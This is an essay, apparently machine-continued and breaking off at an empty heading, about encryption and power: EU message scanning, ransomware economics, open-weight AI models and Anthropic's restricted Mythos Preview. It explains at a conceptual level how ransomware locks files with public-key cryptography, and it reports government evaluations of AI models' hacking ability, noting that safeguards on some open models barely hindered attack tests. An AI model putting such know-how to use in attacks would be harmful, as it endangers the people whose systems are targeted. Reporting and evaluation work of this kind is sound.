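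The government's defence rests on people's power to decide together. It argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that elected governments and independent judges, not "the boardrooms of technology companies", should decide on public safety. This is a serious point, since nobody voted for Apple's default settings. Parliament also passed the surveillance law openly, in 2016. But voters could hardly judge how ministers were using the law while ministers refused to admit that they had used it. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security, argued that an order that could remove encryption from millions of people should not be as secret as a live operation.

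### The European Union's scanning proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse material that could have required services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Critics called it "Chat Control". An app can scan an end-to-end encrypted message only on the user's phone, before encryption or after decryption. Supporters say this leaves the encryption itself intact, but the message is no longer private between sender and recipient if software on the phone may report it.

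Supporters of scanning point first to the number of crimes it uncovers. The main American clearing house received 20.5 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2024, most of them from online companies, which can't detect abuse in messages they can't read. The reliability of scanning depends on what it looks for. To find known images, software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those on a list, which seldom goes wrong. To find new images or attempts to groom children, software has to estimate whether content is abusive. If such software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 messages on a service that carried a billion a day, it would flag about 100,000 innocent messages daily.

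EU governments dropped the explicit obligation to scan from their negotiating position in November 2025, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). Negotiators have since provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest of official and press sources. Companies may scan unencrypted messages voluntarily under a temporary regulation that lasts until 3 April 2028.

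The remaining dispute is about what should replace it. The European Parliament wants to limit scanning to specific targets and require a judge's approval, but the Commission and the member governments disagree, Rudl (2026) reported for the German site Netzpolitik in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. Breyer (2026), an opponent of the law, wrote in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning before governments were due to consider a new mandate on 2 December. That day, Reuter (2026) wrote in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still unsettled, six days before negotiators were supposed to finish.

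Opponents have so far kept encrypted messages out of the law, which increases people's power to refuse. They did this through an elected parliament and public campaigning, and nobody had to install anything. However, the exclusion is provisional and protects only the services that companies have chosen to encrypt.

### Who gained

Ordinary users gained the most protection from default encryption, with the least effort. Thieves on a shared network can no longer read most web traffic, and phone thieves can seldom read what is on a stolen phone. Users can refuse access to strangers much more effectively than to the companies that supply the encryption. British iCloud users lost an important protection because Apple withdrew it after a government order, even though the encryption itself still worked.

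Platform companies gained customers' trust and kept most of their data. Encryption also helped them against competitors. In 2014 researchers noticed that Verizon, an American carrier, was inserting a tracking code into its customers' unencrypted web traffic. HTTPS prevents this, but it doesn't stop a website from tracking the same people. Spyware sellers gained customers, because governments that could no longer read messages on the network would pay to read them on the phone. Intelligence agencies lost access to some content, but large ones could still collect metadata and hack the people who interested them most.

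Two cryptographers had doubted early on that encryption would redistribute power. One was Arvind Narayanan, whose *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?* (2013) looked back at the cypherpunks, activists of the 1990s who expected encryption to free individuals from governments and large institutions. He argued that encryption for security, such as protecting a card payment, had succeeded because it suited the businesses that deployed it. Encryption for privacy against companies and states had mostly failed, he argued, because it was hard to use and required people to stop relying on intermediaries they found convenient.

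Phillip Rogaway was harsher about his own profession. "Cryptography rearranges power," he wrote in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), and it can favour the strong as well as the weak. One of his examples is identity-based encryption, in which a person's email address serves as the public key. This is convenient, but a central authority has to issue everyone's secret keys and can therefore read all their messages. Rogaway thought academics had treated such schemes as puzzles while mass surveillance grew.

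Soon afterwards, WhatsApp's change gave a billion people encryption for privacy without making them learn anything, which partly contradicts Narayanan's pessimism about adoption. But WhatsApp is still an intermediary that decides what the app does, which records it keeps and whether the encryption stays on, so his doubts about the cypherpunks' larger hope have held up better.

The best reply to both is that encryption was worth having even if it overturned no one's power, because it made watching everybody much more expensive. The Washington Post published some evidence for this in October 2013, from an NSA document that Snowden had leaked. On one day in 2012, the agency collected 444,743 email address books from Yahoo and 33,697 from Gmail. Gmail had encrypted its connections by default since 2010, and Yahoo had not. Differences in where the two services were popular may account for some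 of the gap, but a thirteenfold difference is hard to explain without encryption. Yahoo switched to default encryption in January 2014.

Hacking a phone costs far more than copying an address book from a cable. According to a price list that The New York Times described in 2016, NSO charged $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, plus $500,000 for installation. At $65,000 per phone, watching a million people would cost $65 billion even without the installation fee, so a government has to choose its targets. The high price protects a protest movement's thousands of members better than it protects the leaders. The United Arab Emirates arrested Mansoor in March 2017, seven months after he exposed the attack on his phone, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for his public social media posts.

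## Ransomware and the criminal use of public-key cryptography

Encryption protects whoever holds the key, even if someone else owns the data. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for restoring them. It uses the same mathematics as private messaging, but the criminal holds the secret key, so the victim, like an eavesdropper, cannot read the files.

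### Why the victim cannot find the key

An early attempt at ransomware failed because it used shared-key encryption, in which the same key scrambles and unscrambles the data. In 1989 thousands of people received a floppy disk in the post with a program that assessed their risk of catching AIDS. After 90 restarts of the computer, the program, which became known as the AIDS Trojan, scrambled the names of the files on the hard drive and demanded a "licence fee", payable to a post office box in Panama. Specialists found the key inside the program and could then undo the damage for everyone.

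Seven years later, in *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung (1996) described an attack without this weakness. Anyone who catches a malicious program can study everything in it, and they showed that a victim with unlimited computing power could undo any damage that the attacker could undo. But real computers are limited, and public-key cryptography relies on those limits. The program can carry a key that only encrypts data, while the attacker keeps the key that decrypts it.

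In their scheme, the program encrypts each victim's files with a new key, locks that key with the attacker's public key and erases the unlocked copy. In the toy version of RSA with the primes 3 and 11, someone examining the infected computer would find the 33, the locking power 3 and the locked message 31, but not the unlocking power 7. A victim who pays sends the locked key to the attacker, who unlocks it and sends it back without revealing the secret key. Each victim needs a different file key, so one who has paid cannot help the others.

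Young and Yung built a working example for Macintosh computers and kept it contained. It was less than seven kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds. Among other things, they advised defenders to make frequent backups. In a 2017 article also called *Cryptovirology*, they recalled that some people had told them no victim would ever pay. They had published partly to give defenders a head start, but by their account most of the security industry ignored the warning.

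### What bitcoin added

Criminals took almost two decades to turn the idea into an industry. A few tried earlier, and by 2006 a program called Gpcode was locking files with RSA. But collecting the ransom was risky, because a bank could refuse a transfer, reverse it or tell the police who received it, and someone had to pick up payments mailed to a post office box in person.

Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009, let people send money without a bank. It also depends on public-key cryptography, but uses it to sign payments rather than to keep them secret. A bitcoin address works like an account number and is derived from a public key. Whoever has the matching secret key can sign payments from that address. Computers around the world check the signature and record the payment in a public ledger. Nobody has to give a name, and no company can reverse the transfer.

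CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, locked victims' files with public-key cryptography and took payment in bitcoin, and other criminals copied it. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, received its first ransomware reports that year. In FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), bitcoin accounts for 97% of reported transactions. About two-thirds of the reports that mentioned how the criminals communicated listed Tor, a network that uses encryption to hide who is talking to whom.

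Bitcoin was probably not the only cause. In the mid-1990s most home computers connected to the internet only when their owners dialled in, whereas by 2013 whole businesses depended on machines that were always online. CryptoLocker also accepted prepaid cash vouchers as well as bitcoin. Still, RSA had been public since 1977 and the ransomware method since 1996, and neither had led to extortion on this scale before criminals had an easy way to collect payment. Nobody assessing public-key cryptography in 1977 could have foreseen this harm, because much of it depended on a payment system that did not yet exist.

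Later gangs divided up the work. Some write the software and rent it out, while others break into companies and sell access to them. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Someone who doesn't understand encryption or hacking can now buy most of what an attack requires.

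### Three attacks

On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware struck more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept for its own use until somebody leaked it. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was not a specific target, but the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found disruption in at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, and infections at 595 general practices. Five areas sent emergency patients to other hospitals. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments. Officials identified 6,912 of these and estimated the rest from the usual number of follow-up visits. No NHS organisation paid the ransom.

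The attack would have done more damage if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" that evening. Microsoft had released a fix in March, and the health service's technology body had urged everyone to install it but could not make them. Every infected NHS organisation was running either unpatched Windows or a version too old for normal support. With email down, staff shared information over WhatsApp, which relies on public-key cryptography, as the ransomware did. NHS bodies told the auditors that WhatsApp had worked well.

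In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplied roughly 45% of the fuel on the US East Coast. The shutdown led to shortages and a state of emergency in 17 states, according to Kramer Levin's *DOJ Seizes Millions in Ransom Paid to Colonial Pipeline Hackers*. Colonial paid 75 bitcoins. A month later the US Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of them, by then worth about $2.3 million. Investigators had traced the payment through Bitcoin's public ledger to a single address, and the FBI had that address's secret key, as JURIST's *DOJ announces recovery of millions paid in ransom to pipeline hackers* (2021) explains. The government needed the key to move the bitcoins, because there was no bank it could serve with a court order. It did not say how it got the key.

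The largest theft of American medical data began as a February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims. The US health department's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* describes an attack of "unprecedented magnitude" that affected patients and providers nationwide. The final count was 192.7 million people, more than half the US population, according to PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*. The chief executive of UnitedHealth, which owns Change, told the Senate that the company had paid a $22 million ransom in bitcoin, but a second gang soon threatened to publish the same data.

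### How much victims pay

Because the bitcoin ledger is public, outsiders can estimate what criminals earn. The tracing company Chainalysis works out which addresses belong to gangs and adds up the payments they received. Its first totals are usually too low, since it keeps finding more addresses. FinCEN instead counts payments listed in the suspicious transaction reports that US financial institutions file. Its count includes some attempted payments and omits any that nobody reported.

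| Year | Worldwide, Chainalysis | Reported to US authorities, FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion (first estimate) | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | No figure yet |

The two sets of figures are suspiciously close, given that Chainalysis's are supposed to cover the whole world. FinCEN's total is probably inflated by attempted payments, and Chainalysis's certainly misses payments to undiscovered addresses. Chainalysis first put 2024 payments at $813 million and expects its 2025 figure to reach about $900 million, so payments were probably flat from 2024 to 2025.

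There is no full-year total for 2026 yet. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) says activity reached new highs that quarter. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, saw a median payment of $400,000, up 167% in three months, while the average fell 45% to about $1 million. Swings that large suggest a few cases can move the figures a lot. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) also reports that nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment.

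The overall share of victims who pay is harder to establish. Chainalysis put it at 28% in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives earlier figures of about 79% for 2022 and 64% for 2024. But SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports research by the security company Proofpoint, which found that 54% of victims worldwide paid. Coveware's clients have hired experts who tend to advise against paying, which may explain part of the gap. Chainalysis bases its count of attacks on the gangs' own claims, which they have reason to exaggerate. The fall since 2022 is probably real, since response firms see it too. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites one such firm, GuidePoint, whose clients paid in fewer than 21% of cases in the third quarter of 2026.

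The Chainalysis figures, taken at face value, imply that about a third fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024, even though claimed attacks rose by half. Total payments barely changed because the median payment grew from $12,738 to nearly $60,000.

Ransom payments are a poor measure of the harm ransomware does. The casino company MGM refused to pay in 2023 and still estimated its losses at more than $100 million (ASIS International, *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*). The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused about $2.5 billion in economic damage, three times the payments Chainalysis has traced to all ransomware gangs that year. In a survey by the security company Sophos (2026), the median payment fell from $1 million to $769,000, but the average cost of recovery rose.

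### Backups, takedowns and payment bans

A company with good backups can restore its files without the criminal's key. Gangs responded by stealing data as well as encrypting it, and then increasingly by stealing it without encrypting anything. A gang called CL0P did this to more than 100 organisations in early 2021, and Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to a quarter paid. Backups don't protect against this threat, but the criminal has less to sell, because a victim can tell whether a decryption key works but can't check a promise to delete stolen data. When police took over the LockBit gang's servers, they found that criminals often kept the data of victims who had paid.

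Police disrupted ALPHV, another large gang, in December 2023 and LockBit two months later. Payments reported to FinCEN then fell by a third in 2024, and FinCEN links the fall to these operations. But the number of incidents fell by only 2%, and ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare about two months after the police operation against it. The criminals have since scattered into smaller groups. No group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, so closing one down now achieves less. Governments have also imposed sanctions on companies that rent servers to gangs, including AEZA Group and Zservers. These measures seem to have limited the criminals' income more than the number of attacks.

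Paying is also a collective problem. A hospital that pays may get its patients' records back sooner, but the money helps finance an attack on somebody else. Everyone might be safer if nobody paid, yet each victim has a reason to pay. A ban is one way for the public to decide together not to. North Carolina and Florida forbid state agencies and local governments from paying, and in July 2025 the British government said it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Australia requires larger businesses to report payments, which at least makes them harder to hide.

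The argument against banning ransom payments is that a ban would hurt victims who have no other way to recover, and some would pay secretly. Payment rates have fallen a lot without a general ban, which weakens the case for one. But the victims who still pay may be those with the fewest alternatives, so persuasion may not work on them.

### Why almost nobody wants to restrict encryption

Ransom payments and the damage to Jaguar Land Rover together came to more than $3 billion in 2025, and the total cost of ransomware was certainly higher. Encryption also lets people bank, shop and talk to a doctor online without a thief reading or altering the exchange. A study that NIST commissioned in 2018 estimated that a single cipher, the successor to DES, had an economic benefit of at least $250 billion over 20 years. NIST had an interest in a high figure because it had issued the cipher, and neither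 figure includes the harm from cancelled operations or the value of private messages.

Restricting encryption would do little about ransomware, so the comparison does not need to be exact. The code is short and has been public for decades, so criminals could easily keep using it. Key escrow would not help either, since a gang makes its own keys and would not give the government a copy. Criminals who steal data do not need encryption at all, and would find stealing easier if companies encrypted less of their data.

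Young and Yung came closest to proposing restrictions. They wanted administrators to control and audit access to encryption tools on their computers, and warned that building strong encryption into operating systems might make those systems less secure. They were partly right, since CryptoLocker used the encryption functions built into Windows. But browsers need such functions to connect safely to a bank, and Windows needs them to check that updates, including the one that would have protected the NHS from WannaCry, come from Microsoft.

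## Open-weight AI models and who can use them

Anyone with a home computer could run PGP once they had a copy. Open-weight AI models are also easy to copy, since they are mostly files of numbers, but the largest need far more computing power than most people own. Some people who download these models may therefore be unable to run them.

By November 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Lee, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash among the available models. American companies mostly keep their best models closed, though Google releases a family of smaller open-weight models called Gemma.

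### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared models' hacking ability using two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones meant for people with ten years in security. In the second, a model had to attack a simulated company network without human help. One such network has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

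For each open model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that had done about as well and compared their release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI estimates that open models now lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

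AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests. The simulated networks also had nobody defending them, unlike many real ones. AISI warns that the shorter lag may not last, since two closed models made an unusually large jump in April. Price may matter as much as the lag to someone with little money. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

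The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, reached a similar result. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, and its overall ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But the gap varied greatly between tests, as these scores show for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations:

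| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 93% |
| School competition mathematics | 99% | 99.5% |
| Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 42% | 80% |
| Turning known browser flaws into working attacks | 21% | 57% |

Every strong model scores near the top on the easier tests, which hides the difference between them. This may be why *Model Panic*, an essay from the American think tank R Street, put GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models. Z.ai ranked its model's coding above Opus 4.7's. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers.

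Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to matching models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that K3 scored 88.3 on a test of working in a computer terminal, while OpenAI's Sol scored 88.8. In professional work such as writing reports, K3 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which implies that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The companies ran most of these tests themselves.

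The lead also depends on who released a model most recently. On 1 September, closed models held the top four places in an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and open models held the next four. By mid-October the top eight were all closed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Open models lag closed ones by an average of about four months by one estimate and 4.4 months by another.

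Mozilla's figures imply that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. At that rate, open models' lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the closed model can manage 12 hours of work, the open one can manage about seven.

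The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models hardly matters to a charity that wants to translate leaflets or build a website. It matters more when the charity has an opponent who uses the newest model, for instance to look for flaws in the charity's software. So open weights can greatly increase what people can do for themselves while still leaving them less capable than anyone with access to the best closed models.

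### What it takes to run one

To run quickly, a model needs all its weights in fast memory, normally on specialised chips called accelerators. Reports of the largest models' sizes differ, and CAISI gives no figure for GLM-5.2, so this example assumes a model with 744 billion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up 744 gigabytes (GB). A common type of accelerator holds 80 GB, so the owner needs ten. Together they hold 800 GB, which leaves only 56 GB for working memory. This holds the text the model is processing, so longer texts and more users require more of it.

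Storing each weight less precisely saves memory, at some cost in quality:

| Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | 80 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,488 GB | 19 |
| 1 | 744 GB | 10 |
| ½ | 372 GB | 5 |

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight, as Z.ai apparently does for its own customers, and confirmed that this did little harm to the results. Even the five-accelerator version would cost more than most households could afford, since each accelerator sells for at least thousands of dollars.

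An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 GB of memory. If 12 GB are free and each weight takes half a byte, it can hold a model with 24 billion weights, about 3% of the assumed size. A smaller model can still be useful, and a good new one may beat a much larger old one. But Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single accelerator scored 23 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's index. The best open model that fits on a server scored ten points below it.

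The essay *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open models "often remain inert for most users" because running them at scale takes expensive equipment and skilled staff, which a small number of hosting companies supply. Professional developers have this problem too. In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla's report, 27% named computing and infrastructure costs as a major challenge with open models, more than named any other challenge.

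Most people who want to use a large open model therefore rent somebody else's computers, as they would with a closed one. Lee recommends a service called Maple, which costs $20 a month. People who rent can lose some of the control that open weights were supposed to give them. theCUBE Research rates open weights highly for control over operations, but warns that a customer who hands the work to an outside service will "quietly re-open the door".

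Even so, a rented open model has an advantage over a closed one, because any company with the equipment can offer the same weights. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices for model output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, but customers who objected could look for another host. When Anthropic disabled two of its models in June, customers could not get them from anyone else. Open weights therefore give people who never download a model some power to refuse a particular company's terms, as long as several companies keep hosting it.

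### Private AI for dissidents

The risk of surveillance gives dissidents a stronger reason than price to avoid closed models. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a hypothetical activist planning the next day's protest on her laptop. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read what she types. Her government can demand those records, and a spy or disloyal employee could steal them. She may also lack the bank card that closed services usually require. An open-weight model running on her laptop needs no account, and her questions never leave the machine.

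Governments can also cut off hosted models. Russian officials have proposed laws that could block ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unless the companies run them on infrastructure the state controls, according to a newsletter from the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), the group Gladstein works with. Governments could make open models harder to get by blocking the websites that distribute them, but people could still copy the files from one another.

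HRF has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. Gladstein has seen activists create online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet is down. The activists described what they wanted to an AI agent, so they did not need to hire programmers. This is good evidence that AI can increase a small group's power to act, but weaker evidence that activists need open weights. Gladstein does not say which models they used, and HRF's own system also offers closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He also does not report whether any of this software changed what a government did.

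Gladstein concedes that running a model on one's own device is "still in the early stages". Anyone can run a small model on a phone, but models that small are not powerful enough for the agents activists need. Small models can do narrower jobs, such as translation. In another newsletter, HRF recommends TranslateGemma, a set of open models from Google that translate between 55 languages and can work offline, so an activist can read a foreign document without sending it to anyone.

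For larger jobs, the Human Rights Foundation and Maple both use a compromise called a trusted execution environment. The model runs in a protected part of someone else's computer, where the hardware keeps the data encrypted in memory so the computer's operator can't read it. Before sending anything, the user's device can check a signed statement of which program is running there. The foundation compares this to Signal, whose servers pass on messages they cannot read.

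Users of such a service still have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have broken protections of this kind before. The host can also close an account or shut down, and a government can block the service. A company could offer a closed model in the same way. The privacy argument therefore favours open weights mainly because closed developers have not made this kind of protection standard. Permanence is a stronger argument for open weights, since only a downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker decides.

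Dissidents who depend on Chinese models face a further problem. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party's control of information is embedded in these models. An activist could have complete privacy and still get answers that follow the party's line. Someone with the right skills can retrain an open model to remove such bias, but only if they notice it.

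### Does openness free users or developers?

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, has a longer record than open-weight AI. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that open-source software freed developers rather than the computer users it was meant to free. In the early decades of computing, developers and users were often the same people. Laboratories bought machines and wrote much of their own software, and manufacturers often supplied the code so customers could change it. Bell Labs licensed its Unix operating system to universities for $150 to $800, and programmers at different institutions improved it.

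Most later users could not program, so the right to change the code did little for them directly. For example, Android is built on Linux, one of the most successful open-source programs, but few owners of Android phones could change how their phones work.

However, users can benefit from open code without reading or changing it. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* describes how Netscape and Microsoft each wanted to dominate both web browsers and the server software that delivers web pages in the 1990s. Apache, a free server program that anyone could extend, overtook both companies' server products, so neither company controlled both browsers and servers. This protected even people who had never heard of Apache from a monopoly, but it didn't give them the control over their own computers that the free-software movement had wanted.

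AI also weakens Kelkar's distinction, because people can now create software by describing it in ordinary language. Gladstein's activists were users who became developers of a sort, since they could change an app to suit themselves, though not the model that generated it.

Kelkar also argues that supporters of open AI want different things, so the same release may not serve them all. Downloadable weights can help a business that wants low prices or a dissident who wants privacy. But researchers who want to build models independently of the large companies also need training data and computing power. Mozilla examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

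### Who uses open models and who earns money from them

Developers have taken up open models quickly. In Mozilla's survey, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open, and seven of those were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though, and its figures leave out use of ChatGPT's own app and of models run at home.

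Governments also use open-weight models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, whose author helped compile an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 that involve language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they built the model, 23 used an existing open one for at least some of the work. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Singapore based one of its national models on Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Building on an open model lets a small country get a model in its own language without paying for all the training, which gives it some independence from American companies.

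Some groups have built AI tools that no company was likely to sell them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand has made speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. In doing so, a community also decided together the terms on which others may use its language.

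Makers of open models receive very little of the revenue from AI. In July Mozilla said that open models had about a third of real-world AI usage but only 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report for a usage share of 20%, measured by text processed, and the same 4% of revenue. On these figures, closed models earn between 6 and 12 times as much as open ones for the same amount of use. Users of open models keep much of that difference because they pay less.

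It is also unclear who will keep paying to train open models. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and by July 2026 its market value was about $65 billion, roughly 600 times that revenue. Investors evidently expect enormous growth, but any rival may host a model whose weights Z.ai has given away.

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argues that successful open models would eventually leave the state to provide AI. *Open-source communism*, a reply to Ball, summarises his reasoning. If open models become as good as those of the big companies, customers will stop paying for closed ones, and the companies will struggle to raise money and have to cut their research. Ball thinks governments would then replace investors as the source of funding.

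The reply to Ball is that he applies ordinary economics to a field that has often behaved differently. Companies have made a great deal of money by selling services or hardware that go with free software. Closed developers also still take 96% of the revenue, which counts against Ball for now. But these developers can sell models that are several months ahead, and his argument is about what would happen if they had no lead.

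If the state provided AI, the public would not necessarily be weaker. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Citizens of a democracy can influence a public model through elections, much as they can a public broadcaster, but they have no vote at OpenAI. In a dictatorship, a state-run model is what Gladstein's activist needs to avoid, though if the state released the weights, she could at least run a copy privately.

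### Commercial interests in the dispute

Nvidia, which makes most AI accelerators, is the best-known corporate supporter of open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter from the summer, argues that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem as well as on having the single best model. By November more than 150 companies had signed it, according to Gladstein. Nvidia has also bought Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open models, and invested in Reflection AI, a start-up that plans to let businesses build their own models. Open models still need chips to run, so Nvidia can profit from them even when they are free.

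OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on people paying for access. OpenAI's finance chief told investors in August that businesses now supply most of the company's revenue (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Have a New Threat to Worry About*). Free models compete directly for those customers. In late September, Anthropic warned in a report that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has dismissed the idea of people running models on their own home computers (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI*).

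Developers have cited safety before when keeping a model closed. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, partly because it feared they would be used for spam, and released them nine months later. RedMonk's *Open Weight Models* (2026) suggests that vendors later chose closed models at least partly to create a scarcity they could profit from.

These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, but they don't make either side wrong. AISI, a public body, accepts that open models offer privacy and permanence, but it also found that the safeguards on recent ones barely hindered its hacking tests. So the main factual claims of both sides hold up, and they disagree about how to weigh them.

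China's government also has an interest in open models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that they help Chinese industry because companies can use them with less computing power. Using AI across China's factories then produces data that can improve later models. Giving models away may therefore benefit the country even if the company that trained them earns little.

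### If Chinese companies stop releasing weights

A government that benefits from open releases can still decide that the models have become too dangerous or too valuable to share. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for AI to stay secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warned against focusing only on the call for openness and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

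On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover some deployment of models abroad but not access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software use a hosted model, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that technology already published as open source would be exempt. The proposal therefore would not affect models people already have, but it could make later ones available abroad only on a Chinese company's computers. Foreign users could still use those models, but without the protection of having their own copy.

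*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, treats the draft as a sign of a possible shift away from openness. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026) had argued in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain downloadable. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, was more cautious, saying that Beijing was not stopping the releases but was making clear that it could. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November.

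European governments face the same difficulty when they use open models to reduce their dependence on American companies. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. This warning is too strong for models already released, since a downloaded model keeps working without its maker. But it is right about future models, because few organisations can afford to train a replacement.

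Mozilla's figures give a rough idea of how quickly a frozen model would fall behind. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights for a year, nobody replaced them and closed models kept improving at the same rate, the lag would grow from 4.4 months to 16.4. The best closed model could then do tasks about eight times as long as the best open one could. American companies might release weights instead, and Nvidia would have good reason to fund them. An activist who had saved a copy of GLM-5.3 could keep using it privately, but it would help her less each month against a government with newer models.

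## Early access for defenders: Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, and in 2026 Anthropic tried to use that gap to get software fixed before attackers could exploit it. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could look for flaws in software they build or maintain.

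Anthropic was cautious particularly because Mythos Preview could build exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Earlier models could already find many flaws. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine small steps into a complete attack. Better flaw-finding may help either side, because defenders can repair the flaws they learn about. Exploits mostly help attackers, though defenders also use them to check that a flaw is serious.

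### What the head start produced

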